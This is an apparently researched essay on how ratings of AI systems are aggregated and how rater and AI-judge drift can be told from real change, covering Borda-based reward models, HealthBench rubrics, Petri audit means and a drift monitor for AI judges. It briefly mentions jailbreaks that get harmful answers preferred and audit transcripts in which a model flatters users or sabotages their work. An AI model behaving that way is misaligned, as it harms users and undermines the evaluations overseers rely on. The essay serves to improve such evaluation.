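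In a Borda count, each rater gives an answer a score equal to the share of answers they rank below it. This creates a common unit by treating one place in any rater's ranking as equal to one place in any other's. Hedden and Nebel call using Borda scores "smarting up" an ordinal scale, and object that it is arbitrary.

One problem is that strong preferences count for too little. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for students applying to college. Most users come from richer families and would rather not read about a grant for poorer students. If 80% of users lose 1 unit of value when the chatbot mentions the grant and 20% gain 50, the average gain is 9.2. But a reward model trained on everyone's comparisons learns to leave the grant out.

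A Borda count can pick the wrong answer even when the majority is right about every pair. Suppose three raters rank three answers A, B, C and value them at 10, 1 and 0. Two others rank them B, C, A and value them, in that order, at 2, 1 and 0. A has the highest average value, at 6, and a majority prefers it to each of the others. But A wins 60% of its comparisons, while B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, an average of 70%, so the reward model puts B first. Without C, it would have put A first, so a developer can change the winner by adding an inferior answer to the data.

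Raters can exploit this. If the three who favour A falsely claim to prefer C to B, B's average falls to 40% and A wins. Averaging ratings has a similar weakness, since raters can exaggerate by using only the ends of the scale. Averaging also gives more influence to people with extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous.

Pooling does little harm when raters differ only by random noise that has the same distribution for every answer. Under mild conditions on that noise, the Borda order then matches the order of average values. In general, though, no method can recover the order of average values from anonymous comparisons, however many there are.

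Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect of mixing criteria on a public dataset from Anthropic. Raters had judged half of the pairs of answers by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness, but a reward model trained on all the pairs isn't given the criterion used for each one. The researchers measured how often each reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safeguards.

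| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Picks the more helpful answer on ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Trained on harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Trained on both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Trained on both, predicts a range of scores, judged by the low end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The model in the last row estimates a distribution of scores for each answer instead of a single number. An answer that is helpful but harmful gets a wide distribution, because raters using different criteria disagreed about such answers. Ranking answers by a score near the bottom of the distribution penalises that disagreement. This roughly halved the preference for harmful answers compared with ordinary training on both halves, and reduced helpfulness by two percentage points. The improvement came from the cautious ranking, since ranking by the same model's average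 scores did worse than ordinary training, at 32.1%.

### Rubric points

Some evaluations replace an overall rating with a list of yes-or-no criteria, each worth a number of points. In HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations that OpenAI published in 2025, doctors wrote criteria for each conversation and gave each criterion between −10 and 10 points. An AI judge decides which criteria an answer meets. The answer's score is its point total divided by the highest total it could have earned, and the benchmark averages these scores over conversations.

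The points are exchange rates of the kind that Nebel's approach allows. A doctor who gives 10 points to recommending an ambulance and 2 to a clear layout has judged the recommendation to be worth five times as much as the layout. Adding the points makes sense if the doctor meant that ratio and didn't just use 10 as a label for "very important".

Dividing by the total points for good criteria makes each point count for more in some conversations than in others. Suppose recommending a dangerous dose loses an answer 10 points. An otherwise perfect answer with that mistake scores 50% if the good criteria add up to 20 points, and 75% if they add up to 40. The mistake lowers the score twice as much in the first conversation because the doctors listed fewer good things to say. Dividing prevents conversations with long rubrics from dominating the average, but it also gives a question about dry skin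 the same total weight as one about chest pain.

A score of 50% can also hide what went wrong. An answer that earns half the available points and does no harm gets the same score as the otherwise perfect answer with the dangerous dose. Reporting how often answers met each of the most serious negative criteria would distinguish the two.

### Mean scores in behavioural audits

Automated audits with Petri, which average an AI judge's scores from 1 to 10, combine several of these problems. Suppose the judge scores 100 transcripts from each of two models, where a higher score means worse behaviour:

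| | Scores | Mean | Median | Share scoring 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model M | 98 transcripts at 1, 2 at 10 | 1.18 | 1 | 2% |
| Model N | 82 transcripts at 1, 18 at 2 | 1.18 | 1 | 0% |

M behaved well in almost every transcript but got the worst possible rating in two, while N had only minor lapses. Their means are equal because two transcripts rated nine points above the minimum add as much as 18 rated one point above it. Equal means reflect equally bad behaviour only if a 10 is exactly nine times as bad as a 2, with both measured from a 1. If a 2 stands for mild flattery and a 10 for sabotaging a user's work, few people would accept that ratio. The models also have the same median.

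M's mean is also less certain, with a standard error of about 0.13 compared with 0.04 for N, because it depends so heavily on two transcripts. If the transcripts are independent, M's true rate of extreme behaviour could plausibly be between 0.2% and 7%.

Averaging over judges can also hide disagreement between them. The published figures for Claude Mythos Preview combined scores from three AI judges. Scores of 10, 1 and 1 have the same mean as 4, 4 and 4, but in the first case one judge has either found something serious or made a mistake, while in the second all three agree on a moderate problem. A judge that spreads its scores more widely also has more influence on the result. Standardising the judges' scores would be especially risky here. When nearly every transcript scores 1, a judge's standard deviation comes mostly from the few bad ones, so dividing by it shrinks the scores of the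 cases the audit is meant to find.

The mix of scenarios also weights the mean. Auditors choose scenarios to provoke bad behaviour, so a mean of 1.18 does not estimate how a model behaves in ordinary use. Adding 100 easy scenarios in which M always scores 1 would lower its mean to 1.09 without any change in the model. Two models' means are comparable only if both models faced the same scenarios in the same proportions.

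Developers should therefore publish the mean along with the number of transcripts at each score, separately for each dimension and each judge, and the margin of error for the rare high scores. They should also describe the worst transcripts, since two transcripts that both score 10 may differ enormously. Where two models' distributions cross, developers can report how much worse a high score must be than a low one for the models' order to change. For M and N, the order changes when a 10 is nine times as bad as a 2, so anyone who thinks a 10 is worse than that should prefer N.

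## How do ratings drift over time, and can drift be told from real change?

Suppose a chatbot's average rating falls from 3.8 in March to 3.5 in June. The chatbot may have become worse, but its raters may also have become stricter, been joined by a stricter rater, or started seeing its answers next to a competitor's better ones. Changes that push the average in opposite directions can also cancel out. A developer who looks only at the average could undo a good update or miss a harmful one.

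### What overlapping raters can show

Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, treat each score as a sum of three parts:

score = θ + γ + ε

Here θ is the quality of the AI system at the time, and γ is the rater's severity, which is negative for a strict rater. The noise ε includes the effect of unusually easy or hard cases. The equation resembles the Rasch model without its thresholds, so it assumes the scores are evenly spaced.

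If two raters score outputs from the same week, θ is the same for both, and the difference between their averages estimates the difference in their severity. If one rater scores outputs from two weeks, the rater's severity, γ, cancels, and the difference between the weekly averages estimates how much the system changed. Developers can therefore correct for a new rater's severity if that rater's work overlaps with an old rater's.

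A change in average ratings measures a change in the system only if each rater's severity stays the same. If every rater's average rises by 0.3 between March and June, the system may have improved by 0.3, or it may be unchanged while every rater has become 0.3 more lenient. An improvement of 0.1 and a shift in leniency of 0.2 would also produce the same rise. More raters, more outputs or more overlap can't distinguish these explanations, because they all predict the same scores. The developer needs items whose quality can't have changed, or evidence that doesn't come from the raters.

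A change in the comparison items has the same effect. If a strong competitor in the batch lowers every rater's scores by 0.3, the equation has no term for this, so the drop appears as a decline in the system.

### An agent that improved while its scores stayed flat

Zhang and Esposito studied Zara, an AI agent that conducts video job interviews for the recruiting firm micro1. Between March and August 2026, the firm's reviewers scored 2,611 recorded interviews in 14 batches. They used a checklist with nine groups of possible problems, including latency, frozen video and conversation structure. The researchers averaged the nine results into an index and expressed changes in it in standard deviations.

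Reviewer A scored part of every batch and worked alone until 21 May. Reviewer B then joined and scored about half of each later batch, and a third reviewer scored part of one. On the same batches, B's scores were 0.79 standard deviations below A's.

| Scores used | Change in the index per month |
|---|---|
| All scores, unadjusted | 0.002 |
| All scores, adjusted for the reviewer | 0.102 |
| Reviewer A's scores only | 0.124 |

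The raw average stayed flat because B arrived while the agent was improving. In the batch of 10 August, B scored 112 of the 260 recordings, or 43%, which lowered the raw average by about 0.34 (43% of 0.79). From 9 May, when A worked alone, to 10 August, the adjusted index rose by 0.48 and the raw average by 0.13. Over the whole period, the researchers estimate that the agent improved by 0.53 standard deviations.

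B was 1.40 standard deviations stricter than A on latency but only 0.13 stricter on conversation structure, and flagged critical failures less often than A did, so adjusting all of B's scores by the same amount would not have corrected them. The two reviewers disagreed most on questions of degree, such as how long a pause is too long, and least on events, such as whether the video froze.

The improvement is real only if the two reviewers didn't both become more lenient. Zhang and Esposito state this assumption but can't test it with their scores. They consider it plausible because the checklist and the reviewers stayed the same. Drift in one reviewer relative to the other would have changed the gap between A's and B's scores. That gap ranged from 0.53 to 0.90 across nine batches, which is more than chance would explain, and its standard deviation is about 0.11 after allowing for sampling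 error. A shared drift would have to be much larger than that to explain the whole improvement, but two people who watch the same agent for months could well get used to the same faults.

Other evidence supports a real improvement. From May to September, support tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical issues, and by about 7% a month relative to the estimated number of interviews. Complaints don't pass through the reviewers, although they depend on who the candidates are. Referrals supplied 79% of applicants to jobs posted in April but only 44% in August, and applicants who weren't referred may have been more or less likely to complain.

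The improvement was also concentrated in problems the engineers had worked on. The share of interviews with a fault in conversation structure fell from 63% to 23%, while four of the nine groups showed no trend. If the reviewers had just become more lenient, more of the scores should have risen, but several groups had almost no faults to begin with, so their scores had little room to rise. The reviewers' overall impressions, on a scale from 1 to 10, showed no clear trend. Some improvement is likely, but the figure of 0.53 depends on the untested assumption.

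The agent's quality also changed when nobody had knowingly altered the agent. The largest jump in the index came around 1 June, seven weeks after the last update to the live agent. Possible causes include a setting that the change log didn't record, an update by the company that supplied the underlying model, and a different mix of candidates. Zhang and Esposito estimate that after about five weeks without new scores, the firm could no longer tell whether quality had changed by as much as it did with the biggest update. The estimate is rough because there were only 14 batches, and anything from 1 to 21 weeks fits the data.

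### Graders who change their criteria

A rater's standards can change simply because the rater sees more examples. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) asked nine software practitioners to give a model's outputs a thumbs up or down and to build automatic checks that matched their grades. Most worked on a task where the model picked out well-known people and things from tweets. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted their existing criteria.

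Two participants, for example, at first rejected any output that contained an entity other than a proper noun. After seeing how often this happened, they wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. To stay consistent with earlier grades, one of them also twice gave a thumbs down to an output that seemed acceptable, so that participant's later grades no longer matched their opinion.

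Participants had at most 40 minutes with the tool, so the sessions show how standards begin to move but not how far they move over months. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would settle those standards, because participants were adapting their criteria to the outputs in front of them. A new model with different faults could start the process again. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) reports a similar pattern, in which people added criteria about formatting and readability after seeing outputs. It asks whether these people are changing their standards or only responding to the peculiarities of one set of outputs. If they are only responding to those peculiarities, their new criteria may not suit the next set.

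Freezing the criteria would keep scores comparable but could hide new problems. Zhang and Esposito describe a test version of the interviewing agent that became much worse in June. The average rating for overall impression, which came almost entirely from one reviewer, fell from 8.5 to 3.9 out of 10. The checklist scores barely changed because the checklist didn't cover what had gone wrong. A developer can add a criterion for such a problem, but then has to grade the old outputs by it too before comparing them with the new ones.

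### Feedback that depends on the learner

Teachers may judge an action by whether it improves on what the learner usually does. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested this with crowd workers who trained a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing forbidden squares. After each step, the workers gave feedback on a slider from −50 (punishment) to 50 (reward).

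The researchers had programmed the dog's behaviour in advance. In the first two rounds, some workers saw a bad dog that crossed the forbidden squares, some saw a middling dog that avoided them but took a detour, and others saw a good dog that took the shortest permitted route. In the third round every dog took the detour, so all the workers judged the same first step.

| The dog's earlier behaviour | Average feedback on the same step |
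|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 |
| Middling | −18.3 |
| Good | −10.8 |

MacGlashan and colleagues explain the change of sign with the advantage function, which is the value of an action minus the value of what the learner would normally do. Suppose the bad route is worth 0, the detour 5 and the best route 10. The detour's advantage is then +5 for the bad dog, 0 for the middling dog and −5 for the good one. This fits the first and last rows of the table but not the middle one, where the average was clearly below zero. The workers may have been punishing a lack of progress.

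If raters of AI answers behave like this, a model could improve every month and still get the same scores, because the raters' expectations would rise with it. A reward model trained on scores from different months would also get conflicting scores for equally good answers. But the participants in the experiment were teaching, which invites encouragement and correction. Someone asked only to assess an answer may pay less attention to the model's past performance.

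Health researchers use the term "response shift" for a similar effect, in which patients change the standard they use to judge their own health. Suppose a patient rates their health 6 out of 10 before an illness and 6 again a year later, but when asked to look back, now rates their earlier health 8. By the patient's current standard, their health has fallen from 8 to 6. People may misremember how they felt, which weakens this check. Raters of AI answers don't have to rely on memory, because a developer can store old answers and show them again.

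### Inflation of reputation scores

Standards can also fall because honest criticism has a downside for the rater. Filippas, Horton and Golden (2017), in *Reputation in the Long-Run*, found that feedback scores in an online marketplace had risen sharply over time. They attributed some of the rise to more satisfied customers, but at least 35–45% of it to lower standards. *Five-Star Rating?* (2022), INFORMS's announcement of the published version, describes the rise in several marketplaces over more than ten years and says greater satisfaction isn't the reason. The direction of the drift is therefore clearer than its size.

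Filippas and colleagues argue that ratings inflate because raters are reluctant to give bad feedback, and what counts as bad depends on what future customers will infer from it. Suppose most sellers average 4.8. A 4 then looks like a warning, so a mildly disappointed customer who wants to avoid trouble gives a 5. That raises the average and makes the next 4 look even worse. The introduction of a new feedback system supported this explanation. Raters were candid while their feedback was private, but scores began to inflate once it became public.

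Paid raters who score anonymous AI answers have little reason to spare anyone's feelings, so this pressure probably matters more for public reviews of AI products. Once inflation has pushed nearly every score to 5, those scores also can't rise to reflect further improvement, and adjusting for raters' severity can't fix that.

### When the competition improves

Scores can fall even if the system and the raters' general standards stay the same. In *Back to the Future*, Le Maguer, King and Harte (2022) took the best speech system of each older type from a 2013 competition and added four modern ones. ADAPT's *Innovative Research Sheds Light on Limitations of Popular Evaluation Metric* reports that the same researchers found, in four experiments, that both better and worse systems in the test affect average listener scores.

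Adding a fixed amount to old scores can't correct for a change in which systems are tested, because the change doesn't shift every score by the same amount. When Cooper and Yamagishi narrowed their listening test to strong systems, scores fell most for those near the bottom of the new test, while the score for a professional audiobook recording rose by 0.15 points. A safer approach is to include some old systems in each new test and compare only scores from the same test.

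### A study that found no drift

In *On the Evaluation of Vision-and-Language Navigation Instructions*, Zhao, Anderson and colleagues (2021) had 37 raters make a total of 11,886 attempts to follow written directions through virtual buildings. To check for changes over time, they grouped each person's attempts into blocks of 50 and found no systematic trend across the blocks.

The raters' success at following the routes stayed flat over time. A computer measured it by comparing each path with the correct one. The raters also scored the directions from 1 to 5, but the analysis of change over time didn't cover those scores, so the study provides no evidence that raters' strictness stays constant. It does suggest avoiding the problem by measuring where people end up, which their opinion of the directions can't change. Such measures still need checking, since people may get better at finding their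 way. They also don't suit tasks like writing a poem, which have no correct result to compare against.

### AI judges that change version

An AI judge's ratings don't drift because of fatigue or tact, but they can change if the company that runs it replaces the model without notice. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) describes a way to tell whether the judge or the system being rated has changed, using reference items with fixed human labels.

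Before monitoring starts, the judge scores the reference items, and the developer records the average gap between its scores and the human labels. During monitoring, the current version of the judge rescores one randomly chosen reference item after every five new outputs. Nothing the AI system does can alter these items or their labels, so if the average gap changes, the judge must have changed.

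The developer also has to decide when a change in the gap is too large to be chance. The usual method compares recent gaps with the starting average and repeats the test after each new result, with a 5% risk of a false alarm each time. These risks accumulate, so just 27 independent tests would produce at least one false alarm 75% of the time. In Li's simulations, this method raised false alarms on 75% of the streams where nothing had changed, and on 67% in a second dataset. When the judge did change, 16 of 60 alarms came before the change.

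Li's method instead keeps a running total for each criterion and each direction of change. Every total starts at 1. The total that looks for leniency is multiplied, after each reference item, by

1 + λ(g − g₀),

where g is the new gap, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and g₀ is its average at the start. The stake λ depends only on earlier results. If the judge hasn't changed, g equals g₀ on average, so the average multiplier is 1 and the total has no tendency to grow. By a theorem of the mathematician Jean Ville, the chance that such a total ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. With five criteria and two directions there are ten totals, so the chance of any false alarm is at most 10%, however long the monitoring lasts and however often someone looks.

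A second set of totals monitors the new outputs for a fall in quality. A rule then combines the two kinds of alarm:

- If neither alarm goes off, the verdict is that nothing changed.
- If the reference items raise an alarm before the new outputs do, or within a set number of outputs afterwards, the verdict is that the judge changed.
- If only the new outputs raise an alarm, or the reference items raise theirs too late, the verdict is that the system changed.

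Li first simulated a version change by replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores with those of Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was slightly more lenient overall. With 200 reference items, the rule detected the changed judge in 60 of 60 runs on HelpSteer2 answers and in 50 of 60 on summaries. All these runs simulated the same version change, so they don't show that the rule would detect others. The rule never wrongly attributed the change to the system in either dataset, but the second alarm responds only to falls in quality, so a more lenient judge was very unlikely to trigger it.

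Telling the judge to score more strictly was a harder test, because the lower scores could be mistaken for a decline in the system. The table shows the verdicts on HelpSteer2 when the rule waited up to 300 outputs for an alarm from the reference items.

| What really changed | Verdict: nothing | Verdict: system | Verdict: judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 58 | 0 | 2 |
| System | 17 | 41 | 2 |
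| Judge | 0 | 3 | 57 |
| Both | 0 | 7 | 53 |

The rule identified the changed judge in 110 of the 120 runs in the last two rows. When both the judge and the system have changed, it reports only the change in the judge, since scores from a changed judge are poor evidence about the system. The developer then has to recalibrate the judge and check the system again. The monitor also missed 17 of the 60 cases in which only the system had become worse.

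The check on the reference items has to detect a change in the judge quickly enough. In another test, Li made the judge's scores much lower and used only 50 reference items, with one new score after every 20 outputs. The rule wrongly attributed the change to the system in 48 of 60 runs, which would have led a developer to try to fix a system that was working as before.

Tempest-Walters (2026), in *Toward AI epidemiology*, proposes simpler records that would also help, such as stamping every score with the version of the policy that the judge applied. Stamps reveal only the changes that someone knows about, while reference items can also reveal an unannounced update. Reference items may still miss a change in how the judge scores one topic, such as computer code, if few of them cover it. The human labels can also go out of date. If people now want shorter answers than they did when they made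 the labels, a judge that still agrees with the labels is wrong by current standards. Replacing the labels solves this, but again raises the question of whether the people who provide them have drifted.

### Scoring old answers again

The same idea works for human raters. Zhang and Esposito's reviewers could have received some March recordings again in August, mixed with new ones and without dates. Suppose the scores for a chatbot came out like this:

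| | Scored in March | Scored in August |
|---|---|---|
| March answers | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| August answers | | 3.6 |

The published average would have risen by only 0.1, from 3.5 to 3.6, because the raters became 0.4 points stricter. By the August standard, the chatbot improved by 0.5, from 3.1 to 3.6. Raters may remember some of the old answers, so the developer would need enough old answers to make this unlikely.

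The empty cell is the score that August's answers would have received in March. If the raters only became stricter by a constant amount, the score would be 4.0. If they also changed what they look for, it could be 3.3, which would mean the chatbot was better by the new standard but worse by the old one. Human raters can't go back to an earlier standard, but a developer who kept the March version of an AI judge could fill in the cell by having it score August's answers.

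### Do rankings escape drift?

Comparing two answers cancels any change in strictness that affects both equally. Similarly, with MacGlashan and colleagues' advantage function, subtracting one action's advantage from another's cancels the value of the learner's usual behaviour and leaves the difference between the two actions' values.

Scores calculated from comparisons still depend on the opponents. Suppose a model beats its only rival 75% of the time, which puts it 1.10 above the rival on the Bradley-Terry scale. If the old rival is replaced by one that scores 1.10 higher, the model wins only 50% of the time, although it has not changed.

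Fitting one set of scores to the comparisons among all the models corrects for this, but the comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so someone has to choose the zero. Suppose a leaderboard sets the average score to zero, and its three models score 1, 0 and −1. Adding a model 3 points better than the best raises the average by 1, and resetting the average to zero lowers the old models to 0, −1 and −2. Keeping one old model at a fixed score prevents this, but that model has to remain available in exactly the same version. When newer models beat it almost every time, the distance to them becomes hard to estimate, so the leaderboard needs models of intermediate strength to connect the old ones with the new.

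Changes in what people value also affect comparisons. Suppose model A scores 3 for accuracy and 1 for brevity, while model B scores 2 and 3. If a point of brevity is worth a quarter of a point of accuracy, A leads by 3.25 to 2.75, and under Bradley-Terry it wins 62% of comparisons. If raters come to value brevity at three-quarters of a point, B leads by 4.25 to 3.75 and A wins only 38%, though neither model has changed. This can happen when graders' criteria change as they see more outputs, or when one group of raters is replaced by another with different priorities.

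Developers can detect a change in how raters judge by keeping some pairs of old answers and asking raters to compare them again later. If the choices on these pairs shift by more than chance would explain, the cause is the raters, because the answers are identical. The shift doesn't show whether the raters now judge better or only differently.
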